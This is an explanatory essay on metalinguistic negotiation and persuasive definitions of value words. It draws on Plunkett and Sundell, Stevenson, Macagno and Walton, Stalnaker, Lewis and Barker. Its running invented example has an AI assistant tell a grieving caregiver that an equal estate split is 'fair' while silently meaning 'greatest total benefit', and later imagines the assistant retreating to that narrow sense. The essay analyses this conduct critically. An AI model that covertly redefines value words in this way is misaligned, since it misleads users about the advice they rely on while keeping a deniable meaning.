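# Overt and Covert Disputes over the Meaning of Value Words in Conversation with AI

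## Arguing about a word by using it

A metalinguistic negotiation is a dispute in which speakers use a word in conflicting ways to advance views about how people should use it. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) named the phenomenon and argued that it is very common but easy to miss, because the speakers appear to be arguing about something other than a word. It matters especially for value terms, which evaluate as well as describe, such as "fair", "harm" or "autonomy", because their meaning can affect what people praise, forbid or pay for. When people ask an AI system a question containing a value term, the answer may use the term in a sense they did not have in mind, without any sign of the difference.

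The standard example is a dispute that Ludlow (2008) heard on WFAN, a New York sports radio station, and describes in *Cheap Contextualism*. *Sports Illustrated* had included Secretariat, a racehorse, in its list of the fifty greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Listeners called in to object to calling any horse an athlete, and the host defended the choice. Plunkett and Sundell, who also use the example, suppose that both sides know how fast Secretariat ran and what he won. More facts of that kind would hardly have helped. As Ludlow remarks, a slightly faster horse, or one that could throw a baseball, would not have settled the matter.

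*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) describes two people who are about to open a restaurant and are discussing how the menu should describe their chilli. After tasting it, one calls it spicy and the other insists that it is not. They may agree about how hot it is, but the label still matters because it will influence who comes to the restaurant and what they order. In an earlier version of the example, the pair are cooking for a party. There the label matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen agrees that a dish is spicy, which is a fact about how cooks behave and not part of the word's dictionary definition.

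The stakes are much higher with "torture". Suppose two speakers in a policy debate disagree about waterboarding, an interrogation method that simulates drowning. One says that it is torture, following the United Nations, which counts any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The other says that it is not, following a former practice of the US Justice Department, which reserved the word for pain rising to the level of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. They could agree on every detail of what the interrogators did and how the prisoner felt. But in a debate about the treatment of prisoners, declining to call waterboarding "torture" suggests that it is unproblematic in the relevant respect, and Plunkett and Sundell think that suggestion is well worth arguing about.

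### How a sentence can convey a view about its own words

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. Someone who says that torture is illegal uses the word to talk about a practice, while someone who says that "torture" has seven letters mentions the word to talk about the word itself. The restaurant owners argued by using the word "spicy", and each still learned how the other wanted to use it. They could have argued by mentioning it instead, with one saying "we should apply 'spicy' to this chilli" and the other replying "no, we should not".

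Barker (2002), in *The Dynamics of Vagueness*, explains how this can happen. A visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in these parts, and his host replies that around here, Feynman is tall. The visitor can already see Feynman's height, so what he learns is that the local standard for tallness is no higher than that. Barker calls this a metalinguistic use. In general, a metalinguistic usage is a use of a word, without mentioning it, that conveys a view about how people do or should use it. On Barker's account, most uses of a vague adjective inform the listener about both the thing and the standard. He models both as changes to the common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation mutually take for granted, including how they are using their words. By contrast, a bare measurement such as "Bill is six feet tall" gives Bill's height but no information about what counts as tall.

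Suppose now that a third guest objects that Feynman is not tall. Everyone can see him, so the guests must disagree about how tall a person must be to count as tall. There is plausibly a fact about how people in the area use the word, and one guest may be mistaken about it. Plunkett and Sundell call this a descriptive metalinguistic dispute. The restaurant owners, by contrast, are deciding on a threshold for spiciness, since it is hard to believe that one already governs their unwritten menu. Plunkett and Sundell call a dispute like theirs, about how people should use a word or what it should mean, a normative metalinguistic dispute or a "metalinguistic negotiation."

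### Why the disagreement is real

Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can genuinely disagree even if they mean different things by a word. Many philosophers have concluded instead that speakers who genuinely disagree must share a meaning, since otherwise they would only be talking past each other. Plunkett and Sundell's argument depends on a few definitions. A dispute is any exchange that appears to express a disagreement. A disagreement is a conflict between what two people accept, where nobody could rationally accept both, and it can exist between people who have never spoken. A dispute is canonical if the conflict lies in what the speakers' sentences literally express, as when one person says that the race was on Saturday and another says that it was on Sunday. It is non-canonical if the conflict lies in something the speakers convey by other means.

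Non-canonical disputes can be ordinary. One person says that a helium nucleus has one proton, and another says that it has two. On a well-known but contested theory of number words, "one" literally means "at least one" and "two" means "at least two", so both sentences are true. The speakers still disagree, because the first has conveyed that there is exactly one proton and the second that there are exactly two.

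Plunkett and Sundell give the radio dispute the same structure, with a difference of meaning added. The host says something true, given what he means by "athlete", and so do the callers, given what they mean. The conflict is between the views they convey about which meaning the word should have in a discussion of the century's greatest athletes. Anyone who doubts that these views conflict can put them into explicit words, as with the two sentences about "spicy" above, and the incompatibility is then obvious. It does not disappear when the speakers go back to conveying the same views indirectly. (Whether the conveyed view belongs to the meaning of the sentence or only to the act of uttering it is a technical question, and Plunkett and Sundell's main argument does not depend on the answer.)

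A caller might protest that he doesn't care about the word, but cares a great deal about whether horses deserve the honours due to people. Plunkett and Sundell accept that a concern like this is probably why he rang. They compare the case to a couple who argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to decide which car to buy. The couple's argument is about the merits of Subarus, but they are having it because of the purchase. Similarly, the immediate topic on the radio can be the word "athlete" even though the caller's motive is a view about honour. This seems right, and it explains why an argument about a word can be heated. It also means that a person who loses such an argument may lose ground on the issue that motivated it.

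Plunkett and Sundell claim that a wide range of disputes can plausibly be analyzed as metalinguistic negotiations, though they do not claim to have shown that any particular dispute is one. The range includes some disputes whose participants would deny that they are negotiating, since on their view speakers need not know that they are doing so.

### Thresholds and standing meanings

The restaurant owners agree that "spicy" means roughly "hotter than some standard set by the context", but they disagree about where to set that standard for one menu. "Athlete" doesn't depend on context in this way. The host and the callers disagree about the word's standing meaning, which ordinarily stays the same from one conversation to the next. The same adjective can give rise to either sort of dispute. People may argue about how much money makes someone "rich" for the purposes of a tax, or one of them may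 want "rich" to measure emotional fulfilment instead of money. The dispute over "torture" is about which definition the word should have, even though the two definitions differ partly in how much pain they require. Each definition fixes that requirement in advance, so the conversation doesn't set it.

Plunkett, Sundell and Sterken acknowledge that some philosophers accept the analysis for thresholds but doubt that disputes over standing meaning belong to the same phenomenon. They reply that people sometimes propose new standing meanings explicitly, so we should expect them to do it tacitly too. That is a good reason to think that tacit proposals happen, but a weaker reason to think that they work by the same linguistic mechanism as disputes over thresholds. The difference matters in practice because a listener who misjudges a threshold still knows what the speaker is measuring, while one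 who misses a change of standing meaning may be wrong about the subject of the conversation.

### Tacit is not the same as covert

"Negotiation" is a technical term here and does not imply goodwill. In their 2023 paper, Plunkett and Sundell list many reasons for starting one. The restaurant owners want to coordinate. A radio host may care much more about the audience than about persuading the caller. Other speakers want to browbeat an opponent, promote a moral view without taking responsibility for asserting it, or just pass the time arguing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich.

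All of these exchanges are tacit, since the speakers press their views by using the word. If the host had said "I propose that we count horses as athletes", he would have begun an explicit argument about the word. Tacit uses can be candid or underhand, so knowing that a use is tacit is not enough to call it overt or covert. The WFAN exchange was tacit but candid, since anyone listening could hear that the host applied "athlete" to a horse and that the callers refused to.

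The issue arises only when a speaker uses a word in a revised sense, one that differs from what the listener would reasonably assume. A cook with a slightly demanding standard for "spicy" is probably not doing this. But suppose an official tells a reporter, "We do not torture prisoners," with the narrow Justice Department definition in mind. This case raises three separate questions.

**Does the speaker announce the sense?** The official might add that by "torture" he means only pain as severe as that of organ failure or death. His use of the word would then be marked, meaning that he openly states its sense, either as a stipulation for the occasion or as a proposal for others to adopt. If he adds nothing, his use is unflagged, even if the reporter realizes which sense he has in mind.

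An unflagged use of a word in a narrow sense is covert if the listener doesn't notice it. A reporter who has read the department's memoranda may recognise the narrow sense of "torture" at once and ask about waterboarding, so she can contest the use even though it is unflagged. The use is covert for a reporter who takes "torture" in its ordinary sense and goes away believing that prisoners do not suffer severely under interrogation.

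A use is covert if the listener doesn't notice the sense in which the word is meant, whatever the speaker intends. The official may have chosen his words to mislead the reporter, or he may have worked in the department for so long that he thinks only of the narrow sense. A reporter who misses that sense ends up with the same false belief either way. If the reporter notices it, the use is unflagged but not covert, even if the official hoped to mislead. Whether he was counting on the reporter to miss it affects how much he is to blame.

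### An invented case: the equal estate

In an invented example, a woman looked after her mother for six years, until her mother died. Her only brother did none of the caring. She asks an AI assistant whether it would be fair to split the estate equally with him, and the assistant answers, "Yes, it is fair."

The assistant is using "fair" for whatever produces the greatest total benefit. In that sense the answer may well be correct. If money does people less good the more of it they already have, and the brother and sister are otherwise in similar circumstances, an equal split will do more good in total than any other. The six years do not affect the calculation, because no division of the money can change the past. The woman would ordinarily and reasonably assume a sense of "fair" in which what each of them did for their mother counts, and the six years are very likely the reason she asked.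 The assistant has changed the standing meaning of the word by replacing her standard with another, rather than applying hers more leniently.

Plunkett and Sundell discuss a similar case, in which two speakers, Bob and Chris, come from different planets. When Bob calls an act "morally right", he means roughly that it maximises overall utility. Chris means that it accords with Kant's Categorical Imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal law. Bob says that lying to promote human happiness is often morally right, and Chris says that it never is. On Plunkett and Sundell's analysis, Bob and Chris genuinely disagree about which concept should guide conduct under the name "morally right". But Chris objects to what Bob says, whereas the woman in the invented case hears a familiar word, takes it in its familiar sense and has no reason to object. By the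 definitions above, she and the assistant have no dispute and so no metalinguistic negotiation, although one would begin if she replied that an equal split could not be fair after what she had given up.

The assistant does not say what it means by "fair", so its use of the word is unflagged. If she does not notice, it is also covert. The example leaves open whether the assistant counts on her not noticing. Suppose she accepts the answer and agrees to the equal split. Has the assistant manipulated her? If it had told her that by "fair" it meant whatever produces the greatest total benefit, would that have solved the problem?

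## Why value words keep their force when their sense is changed

When the assistant in the estate example told the woman "Yes, it is fair", it meant only that an equal split would do the most good in total. But that answer sounds like approval and seems to settle the matter. She would probably have heard it differently if the assistant had said that an equal split would do the most good in total. She would then have had a fact to weigh against her six years of caring, and she might have replied that she was not asking about total benefit.

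Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher of ethics, divided a word's meaning in two. Its descriptive meaning is what it leads people to think about the thing it describes. Its emotive meaning is its tendency to produce feelings and attitudes, such as admiration or contempt. *Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton, 2008) repeats his example of a 59-year-old woman whom a speaker may call an "elderly maid" or an "old spinster". Both terms describe her the same way, but "old spinster" encourages the listener to look down on her.

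### The "culture" example

In a 1938 essay reprinted in *Facts and Values*, Stevenson (1963) imagines a community where "culture" at first meant wide reading and acquaintance with the arts. People admired these qualities, and in time the word itself came to express admiration, because it reminded them of the smiles and tones of voice that usually went with it. They also began to use it to compliment people who had only some of the qualities. Eventually nobody was quite sure what a person had to know to be cultured.

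Suppose a community uses "culture" to praise people who are widely read, but one member cares more about imaginative sensitivity. He grants that someone is widely read, asks what that has to do with culture, and insists that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity, though nobody has used the word in exactly that sense before. If he succeeds, people will admire sensitivity more and book-learning less, because they more readily admire what they have learnt to call by a flattering name. Stevenson calls this a persuasive definition, which changes what a value word describes but keeps its power to commend or condemn.

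Stevenson argues that the force survives because long use has made it a habit. People first admired culture because they admired reading and the arts, but now the word itself evokes admiration. Its descriptive meaning, meanwhile, has become so vague that it can shift without listeners noticing, so they have no reason to resist. Stevenson contrasts this with the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who used "God" for the one substance that he took to make up all of reality. That change was too abrupt to go unnoticed, and orthodox believers soon saw that he meant something different by the word.

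A speaker who talks about "true" culture shows that he is proposing something, but the nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" gave no such sign. They used "poet" in a very narrow sense without defining it, and so denied Pope an honourable title. Stevenson regards this too as a persuasive definition, though a tacit one. The critics did not flag the narrow sense, but their use of it can hardly have been covert to readers who knew that Pope wrote verse. The woman in the estate example has no such clue, because people who use "fair" in its ordinary sense also sometimes call an equal split fair.

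A speaker can also keep what a word describes and change its force, for instance by saying that culture is only fool's gold. Stevenson calls this a quasi-definition. The assistant would be attempting one if it told the woman that fairness is just scorekeeping between siblings. She would still know what "fair" described, and she could hear that the assistant was trying to make her care less about it, so a quasi-definition is usually easier for a listener to notice than a persuasive definition.

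Stevenson thought that persuasion depends on the listener's respect for the speaker as well as on emotive meaning, and that it seldom succeeds unless people are already close to changing their minds. Perhaps the woman was already half inclined to keep the peace with her brother, and the word "fair" was enough to persuade her. Stevenson's evidence comes from observations about usage, such as the linguist Leonard Bloomfield's remark that builders had started selling new houses as "homes" before anyone had lived in them. These observations make the mechanism plausible, but they do not show how strong it is.

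Stevenson's account came with a larger theory, emotivism, which compares ethical sentences to exclamations and commands (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). Someone who rejects emotivism can still accept what he noticed about "culture". Alberto Oya, introducing a Spanish translation of Stevenson's essay, points out that the analysis requires only that a word can keep its evaluative force when its factual meaning changes.

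### The argument behind the word

Macagno and Walton (2008), in *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions*, accept that value words can keep their force when their sense is changed, but reject Stevenson's explanation of it. They argue that if emotive meaning is just an effect on listeners, a word that affects two people differently must mean different things to them. Such an effect also doesn't explain how a word can support a conclusion. They propose instead that value words persuade through implicit arguments, which the listener may not be aware of.

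There are two of these arguments. In an argument from classification, a thing has some property, whatever has that property falls under a certain word, and so the thing falls under the word. In an argument from values, a person judges something to be good, and this gives her a reason to pursue a goal that it supports. Joined together and applied to the estate, they run as follows:

1. An equal split produces the greatest total benefit.
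2. Whatever produces the greatest total benefit is fair.
3. So an equal split is fair.
4. The woman judges fairness to be good.
5. If she judges fairness to be good, she has a reason to choose a fair division.
6. So she has a reason to choose an equal split.

The assistant states only step 3. The woman can supply steps 4 and 5 herself, since she asked the question because she cares about fairness. She did not hear premise 1 either, but it is an ordinary claim about consequences, and she would know how to question it if she knew that it mattered. She cannot know that without premise 2, which gives the revised sense of "fair" by tying it to total benefit. The assistant leaves premise 2 unstated when it does not flag the revised sense, so she will supply her own standard instead, by which the six years count.

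Writing the argument out also shows its flaw. If "fair" means "produces the greatest total benefit" throughout, premise 4 is doubtful, because she has never said that she wants this from the division. If "fair" has its ordinary sense throughout, premise 2 needs a defence that nobody has given. The argument appears to work only because the word changes sense halfway through. Macagno and Walton use the traditional name for this mistake, *quaternio terminorum* ("four terms"). The name refers to an argument that should connect three terms but has four because one word stands for two of them.

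They find the same mistake in a dialogue from Stevenson's 1944 book, *Ethics and Language*. One speaker calls a friend uncultured because he has had little formal education and his sentences are often clumsy. The other grants much of this, but says that "culture" in the true and full sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has. Here the second speaker states his classification premise, so the first can dispute it. Macagno and Walton suggest doing so by asking whether the classification rests merely on an assumption about word usage that is open to doubt. The woman could ask this too, but nothing in the assistant's answer suggests that she needs to.

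The six steps describe what would have to be true for the answer to give her a good reason. They don't show what she thought, and she may simply have felt reassured, as Stevenson would expect. Even then, if she came to doubt the advice, she would have to challenge premise 2.

### How a silent definition can bind the listener

Macagno (2013), in *Acts and Strategies of Defining*, treats defining as a way to affect people's commitments, the positions that others in a conversation can hold them to. A speaker may remind an audience of a shared meaning, stipulate a new one or argue for it. A speaker may also define a word implicitly, by using it as if everyone had already agreed on its sense. Macagno regards this implicit redefinition as the most powerful way to commit people to a meaning that they have not agreed to and cannot accept.

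Suppose the woman answers, "All right, if it's fair," and then mentions that her brother is much poorer than she is. By the assistant's standard, a fair division would give him more than half, and the assistant could present this as a consequence of what she had already accepted. Ordinarily, a person who proposes a new sense for a word has to defend it, but here the burden would be on her to explain why she was going back on her agreement.

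Macagno's claim is right about how the conversation may proceed, but it would be too strong as a claim about what she owes anyone. She accepted the sentence as she reasonably understood it and could truthfully say that she never agreed to anything else, but she would first have to discover that it had two senses.

It can take years for a word's special sense to be made clear. Macagno and Walton quote Marco Capria's criticism of a 1968 book in which the political scientist Samuel Huntington classified apartheid South Africa as a "satisfied society". Students at Yale used the book for many years. After the mathematician Serge Lang attacked it, Huntington told a magazine that the phrase was a technical term, meaning that the people were for some reason not protesting, whether their lot was good, fair or awful. A student who took "satisfied" in its ordinary sense would have believed that South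 Africans were content, which Huntington's definition did not imply.

### Whether persuasive definitions are deceitful

Some logicians have condemned persuasive definitions in general. *Is Every Definition Persuasive?* (Pruś and Aberdein, 2022) quotes Richard Robinson, who in 1950 called them "at best a mistake and at worst a lie". He objected that such definitions get people to change their valuations while thinking that they are correcting their knowledge of the facts. Patrick Hurley, in a logic textbook, says that such a definition is disguised as an honest assignment of meaning.

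Stevenson warns that persuasion can gain a spurious appeal when people present it as logical analysis, and he thinks it succeeds partly because listeners fail to notice it. But he denies that persuasive definitions are less respectable than other definitions. He thinks Pope's critics may have had a point, because their narrow use of "poet" drew attention to real differences between Pope and Shakespeare or Milton.

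Douglas Walton, the argumentation theorist, defended persuasive definitions more actively. In his view, someone who openly widens "cultured" to include an unschooled man is not deceiving anyone but arguing for a new usage, which the audience may accept or resist. He also conceded that a redefinition can deceive as soon as it departs from the audience's existing usage. He therefore differs from Stevenson mostly in emphasis, and his real disagreement is with Robinson.

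Robinson's charge fits the estate example much better than the "culture" dialogue, where it fails because the second speaker says what he means by the word and so lets his friend see that a valuation is at stake. The woman takes "Yes, it is fair" to mean that the split meets the standard she already has, which is the false impression Robinson describes. Part of the charge still doesn't apply to her case. Stevenson's community learns to admire imaginative sensitivity, but the woman doesn't learn to admire total benefit, because nobody has mentioned it. Her values stay the same, and she approves of a division that they may not support. In one respect this is worse for her than being talked into a new value, which she could at least identify and reconsider later.

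Stevenson's formulations differ on whether the speaker must intend to persuade. In 1938 he called a definition "persuasive" only if the speaker gave it mainly to change people's interests. His broader formulation, quoted in ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, covers definitions that people use "consciously or unconsciously" to redirect attitudes. The broader formulation suits the estate example, which doesn't specify the assistant's purpose.

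### Telling acceptable definitions from unacceptable ones

Pruś and Aberdein count a definition as persuasive if a speaker offers it to support a claim and an alternative definition exists. They propose four rules, based largely on Walton's work, for evaluating such definitions. People should treat a definition in a discussion as an argument, and whoever offers it should bear the burden of proof. There must be a sufficient reason to replace the existing meaning, and the context must allow persuasive definitions.

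The rules work fairly well when somebody states the definition. Macagno and Walton discuss a textbook dialogue by Robert Ennis in which Mary has cut into a lunch line and John calls her selfish. Mary replies that being selfish means acting on one's own desires, and that everyone always does this, so he cannot condemn her for it. John can ask for a sufficient reason to replace the existing meaning. Mary's reason is that her definition makes selfishness a purely factual matter, which is a poor reason because the definition does so by making the word apply to everything anyone does.

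The rules help the woman much less. She cannot treat a definition as an argument, or demand a defence of it, if she doesn't know that the assistant is using one. Someone who applied the rules to the conversation afterwards would find that the assistant gave no reason for departing from the ordinary sense. But that reader would still have to decide how good a reason a value term requires, and whether a request for advice is a context that allows persuasive definitions. Pruś and Aberdein say only that their rules may help people to formulate criteria in future, and they leave open how to evaluate disguised definitions. The rules are useful in an open dispute but do not reliably separate acceptable definitions from unacceptable ones.

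An older proposal, by Keith Burgess-Jackson, is that a speaker may legitimately redefine a vague word to settle borderline cases, which neither clearly fall under the word nor clearly fall outside it. An equal split between people who did unequal amounts of caring is plausibly a borderline case of "fair", so the assistant's verdict might well count as legitimate. But if Stevenson is right, vagueness also allows a change of sense to go unnoticed, so the proposal is most permissive where covert redefinition is easiest.

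Macagno and Walton (2010), in *The Argumentative Uses of Emotive Language*, suggest a better test for hidden definitions. They hold that emotive words are often reasonable, and even necessary, in arguments about values, but that using one becomes fallacious when it interferes with critical questioning or conceals the need for it. The assistant's answer fails this test because, without premise 2, the woman cannot see that she needs to ask whether fairness is a matter of total benefit.

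The 2010 test detects concealment but does not assess the definition itself. Mary conceals nothing, but her definition is still bad. The assistant's answer would fail the test if the assistant kept its revised sense of "fair" to itself, even if there were excellent reasons for that sense. To judge the concealed sense, a reader of the conversation also needs the demand for a sufficient reason.

### Glosslighting

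Huntington could answer his critics by pointing to a narrow definition of "satisfied society". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a similar practice, in which a speaker uses a familiar word to evoke its everyday meaning while keeping a narrower definition to retreat to. Their paper is about how researchers, companies, journalists and others talk about AI, not how AI systems talk.

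"Alignment" is one example. To the public and policymakers, it suggests moral harmony between AI systems and human values. In technical work, it usually means something much narrower, such as training a system on people's recorded preferences. A developer can therefore seem to offer an ethical assurance while committing only to a particular technique. "Reasoning" is another example. A well-known paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, leaves open whether the model is actually reasoning. Its title nevertheless says that the method "elicits reasoning".

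Glosslighting, unlike a persuasive definition, depends on keeping a word's old sense in use. The man who redefines "culture" wants people to replace the old description with his. Someone who glosslights needs the everyday sense because it impresses the audience, and retreats to the technical sense only when somebody objects. LaCroix and colleagues think this can happen without an intention to deceive, as long as the misleading effect is foreseeable and institutions reward it. They deny that scare quotes or a clarifying footnote removes the speaker's responsibility. They argue from examples like these and do not measure how readers understand the words, so their case is stronger on how speakers retreat to the technical sense than on how many people are misled.

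The assistant could make the same retreat. If the woman objected that an equal split could hardly be fair after what she had given up, it could reply that by "fair" it had meant only the greatest total benefit. That would be true, but the ordinary sense of the word would already have reassured her. She can learn the assistant's definition only by asking for it, whereas a sceptical reader of claims about alignment can look up the technical definitions in published papers before anyone retreats to them.

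## What an unflagged use does to a listener's beliefs

To learn anything from the assistant's answer, "Yes, it is fair," the woman in the invented estate example has to assume a meaning for "fair." She assumes the ordinary sense, in which what each child did for their mother counts. Philosophers of language have studied how people come to share such assumptions and how a remark can change them. Their models and some simple probability give a rough idea of how far the answer would mislead her.

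### What people take for granted

In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. People can accept a proposition without believing it, for instance when they grant a point for the sake of argument. In the simplest version of the model, the common ground is the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that fit the group's shared assumptions. When someone makes an assertion and the others accept it, the group discards the worlds in which it is false.

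Kyburg and Morreau (2000) compare the common ground to a blackboard that all the participants can see. In practice, each person has only her own idea of what is on the board. When these ideas differ, Stalnaker calls the context defective. People notice some defects quickly. If Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?", Bob can tell at once that Alice thinks the baby is a boy. But a context can also be defective while everyone in it believes nothing is wrong, as in the estate conversation.

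Stalnaker remarks that even a liar, if he really intends to communicate, must believe that his listener has the information needed to interpret his lies. An official who falsely tells a reporter that no prisoner suffers severe pain wants her to understand exactly what he says. But if he tells her "we do not torture prisoners" and secretly uses a narrow definition of "torture", he needs her to misunderstand him by taking the word in a broader sense.

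### Accommodation

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compares a conversation to a baseball game, in which the current score determines what counts as correct play. A batter needs four balls to walk to first base. If he walks after three, he has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In a conversation, by contrast, the score can change so that a remark counts as correct. If someone says that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who had never heard of any children will normally start to assume that Fred has some. According to Lewis, when a remark needs a presupposition that is missing, the presupposition comes into existence at once, other things being equal and within certain limits. He calls this accommodation. It explains why it would be odd for the speaker to add "and Fred has children", since listeners already assume that he does.

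Standards of precision can change in the same way. If a speaker says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standard drops, and "France is hexagonal" will then pass too. Someone who denies that Italy is boot-shaped, and points out the differences, raises it. Lewis uses this to answer the philosopher Peter Unger, who argued that hardly anything is flat, because he can find something flatter than whatever you call flat, and he thinks nothing can be flatter than a thing that really is flat. Lewis replies that Unger is "changing the score on you". If you call the pavement flat and Unger compares it with a desk, he introduces a standard by which the pavement's bumps matter, but the pavement was still flat by the standard in force when you spoke. Two people can therefore say "flat" and "not flat" without contradicting each other. By the same reasoning, the assistant's "fair" does not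 answer the woman's doubt about her six years of caring, because it applies a standard to which those years are irrelevant.

Lewis adds the condition that the other parties tacitly acquiesce. Stalnaker's account suggests that the woman has not accommodated the revised sense, even though she raises no objection. He describes accommodation as the process by which something becomes common ground because one party recognises that the other already takes it to be so. In his example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister, but he can tell that Alice takes it for granted and is in a position to know, so he does the same. He could also have asked about the sister. The woman has no comparable evidence of the revised sense. She has noticed nothing, so her silence is hardly acquiescence, and Stalnaker's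 description fits her case better than a rule that counts every silence as consent. A covert use normally leaves the revised sense out of the common ground, because a listener accommodates it only if she registers, at least dimly, that the speaker is using the word differently and lets it pass.

Even an easily recognised presupposition may be a poor way to tell a listener something. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. He had not known she had a fiancé. He would certainly want to comment on this, but she has made that awkward by treating it as background. The woman would probably want to comment on a new sense of "fair" too, but unlike the father, who hears the word "fiancé", she hears no word that reveals the new information.

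### One sentence with two unknowns

A listener may be unsure about both the thing a speaker is describing and the standard the speaker is using. *Negotiating Taste* (Barker 2013) represents both kinds of uncertainty by replacing each possible world with a pair of a world and a state of the discourse. The discourse sets the standard for each vague word. "John is tall" is true at a pair if John's height in that world exceeds the standard for tallness in that discourse. A listener who accepts the sentence discards the pairs at which it is false.

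In an invented example, a cook tells a diner, "The chilli is spicy." The chilli's heat is either 3 or 6 on some scale, and "spicy" means having a heat at or above a threshold, which is either 2 or 5. This gives four possible pairs of heat and threshold: (3, 2), (3, 5), (6, 2) and (6, 5).

| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Heat 3** | (3, 2): true | (3, 5): false |
| **Heat 6** | (6, 2): true | (6, 5): true |

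The sentence removes only (3, 5). If the diner knew neither the heat nor the threshold, she still knows neither for certain, but she can now infer that if the heat is 3, the threshold is 2. If she has tasted the chilli and knows that its heat is 3, she began with (3, 2) and (3, 5), so she learns that the threshold is 2. If she knows instead that the threshold is 5, she began with (3, 5) and (6, 5), so she learns that the heat is 6.

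Suppose the heat is 3 and the cook's threshold is 2, but the diner assumes his threshold is 5. What the cook says is true by his standard. The diner discards (3, 5), is left with (6, 5), and concludes that the chilli is much hotter than it is. She has reasoned correctly, but she never considered the true pair, (3, 2).

If she had tasted the chilli first, she would have known that its heat was 3 and, still assuming a threshold of 5, would have judged the cook's sentence false. She could then have told him he was wrong, or lowered her threshold to 2 so that his remark made sense. By lowering it, she would have accommodated his standard without forming any false belief about the chilli.

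A more emphatic word sometimes helps. In his earlier paper on vagueness, Barker treats "definitely tall" as true of someone only if a person of that height would count as tall by every standard still under consideration. If both thresholds are under consideration, "definitely spicy" would leave only the pairs with a heat of 6, because a heat of 3 fails the threshold of 5. If the diner asked whether the chilli was definitely spicy, a cook who had both thresholds in mind would have to say no, but a cook who had only his own in mind would say yes. The woman would face the same difficulty if she asked the assistant whether an equal split was definitely fair.

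### From thresholds to senses

The assistant has changed what "fair" measures, so a second threshold will not represent the difference between its sense and hers. Barker allows that there is not always a sharp line between uses that set a threshold and uses that are "covertly definitional", and that people may be uncertain about what a word means as well as where to draw the line. But he thinks one can reasonably deny that meanings are routinely negotiated, and he repeats Stalnaker's reminder that calling a horse's tail a leg does not make it one. His model is compatible with either view, because it can hold word meanings constant across all the pairs. In *Metalinguistic Negotiations and Cross-Linguistic Disputes*, Oda finds it unclear whether Barker's account of words like "tall" extends to other kinds of words, or to disputes about how people should use them.

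Rudolph (2023), in *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, extends the model by pairing each world with an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to every word. The common ground then includes linguistic commitments as well as factual ones. She imagines two people arguing about whether Buffalo, New York, is in the Midwest. Like the host and callers arguing about Secretariat, they may agree on all the relevant facts, including that the government's definition of the region excludes New York, and even know how the other prefers to use the phrase. If so, they accept the same possible worlds, and a model containing only worlds cannot represent their disagreement. In Rudolph's model, each is trying to get the other to discard certain interpretations.

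Rudolph considers whether Stalnaker's own resources could do the job without this addition. If a voice from another room shouts "I am hungry" and you don't recognise it, you can still learn that whoever is shouting is hungry. Perhaps, in the same way, the speaker in the Buffalo case conveys only that Buffalo falls under whatever "in the Midwest" means. Rudolph objects that this assumes that the world settles what the phrase means, when it is hard to imagine any discovery that would make the two agree. In her view the world does not make an interpretation true or false, and people often adopt one for evaluative reasons. A native of Buffalo may want the city to share in the Midwest's reputation for virtue. (Her main interest is in cases where people disagree about whether their dispute is factual or verbal in the first place.)

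An assertion can thus change the common ground by ruling out worlds, interpretations or both, depending on what the parties already take for granted. Rudolph's earlier paper, *Conceptual exploration* (2021), adds that listeners will understand such a use as the speaker intends only if they realise that the word's meaning is up for discussion. Someone whose friends keep telling him to buy a smartphone might reply, "My laptop is a smartphone." His friends could take this as a proposal to widen the word's meaning, but they would probably think he was joking, since nobody seriously thinks its meaning is open to that much revision. The woman in the estate example has no reason to take the assistant's answer as a proposal or a joke.

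### How much the woman's beliefs change

In the chilli example, each pair is either possible or impossible. The woman's case needs probabilities, because she may think a sense of "fair" is unlikely without ruling it out. Let F be the claim that an equal division gives each child what is due, and let B be the claim that it produces the greatest total benefit. The probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose that before she asks, she gives F a probability of 0.30 and B a probability of 0.80, and treats them as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change her probability for the other. She thinks it 0.95 likely that the assistant will use "fair" in the ordinary sense, meaning F, and 0.05 likely that it will use the revised sense, meaning B. She also assumes that it calls the division fair exactly when that is true in the sense it is using.

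She can then hear "It is fair" in either of two situations:

- The sense is ordinary and F is true: 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285.
- The sense is revised and B is true: 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040.

The total probability of hearing it is 0.285 + 0.040 = 0.325. F is certain in the first situation. In the second it is exactly as likely as it was before, which contributes 0.040 × 0.30 = 0.012. Her new probability for F is therefore

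(0.285 + 0.012) ÷ 0.325 = 0.297 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 0.91.

Her probability that the assistant used the revised sense is now 0.040 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 0.12. This is more than double what it was, but still low enough that she would probably not think to ask. B is certain in the second situation and 0.80 likely in the first, so its new probability is (0.285 × 0.80 + 0.040) ÷ 0.325, or about 0.82, which is only slightly higher than before. This result is odd because the assistant meant only B, yet her confidence in a claim it was not making has tripled.

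If the assistant announces that it is using the revised sense, only the second situation is possible. She then knows that an equal split would do the most good (B goes to 1), but she has learned nothing about whether it gives her what she is due (F stays at 0.30, because the two are independent).

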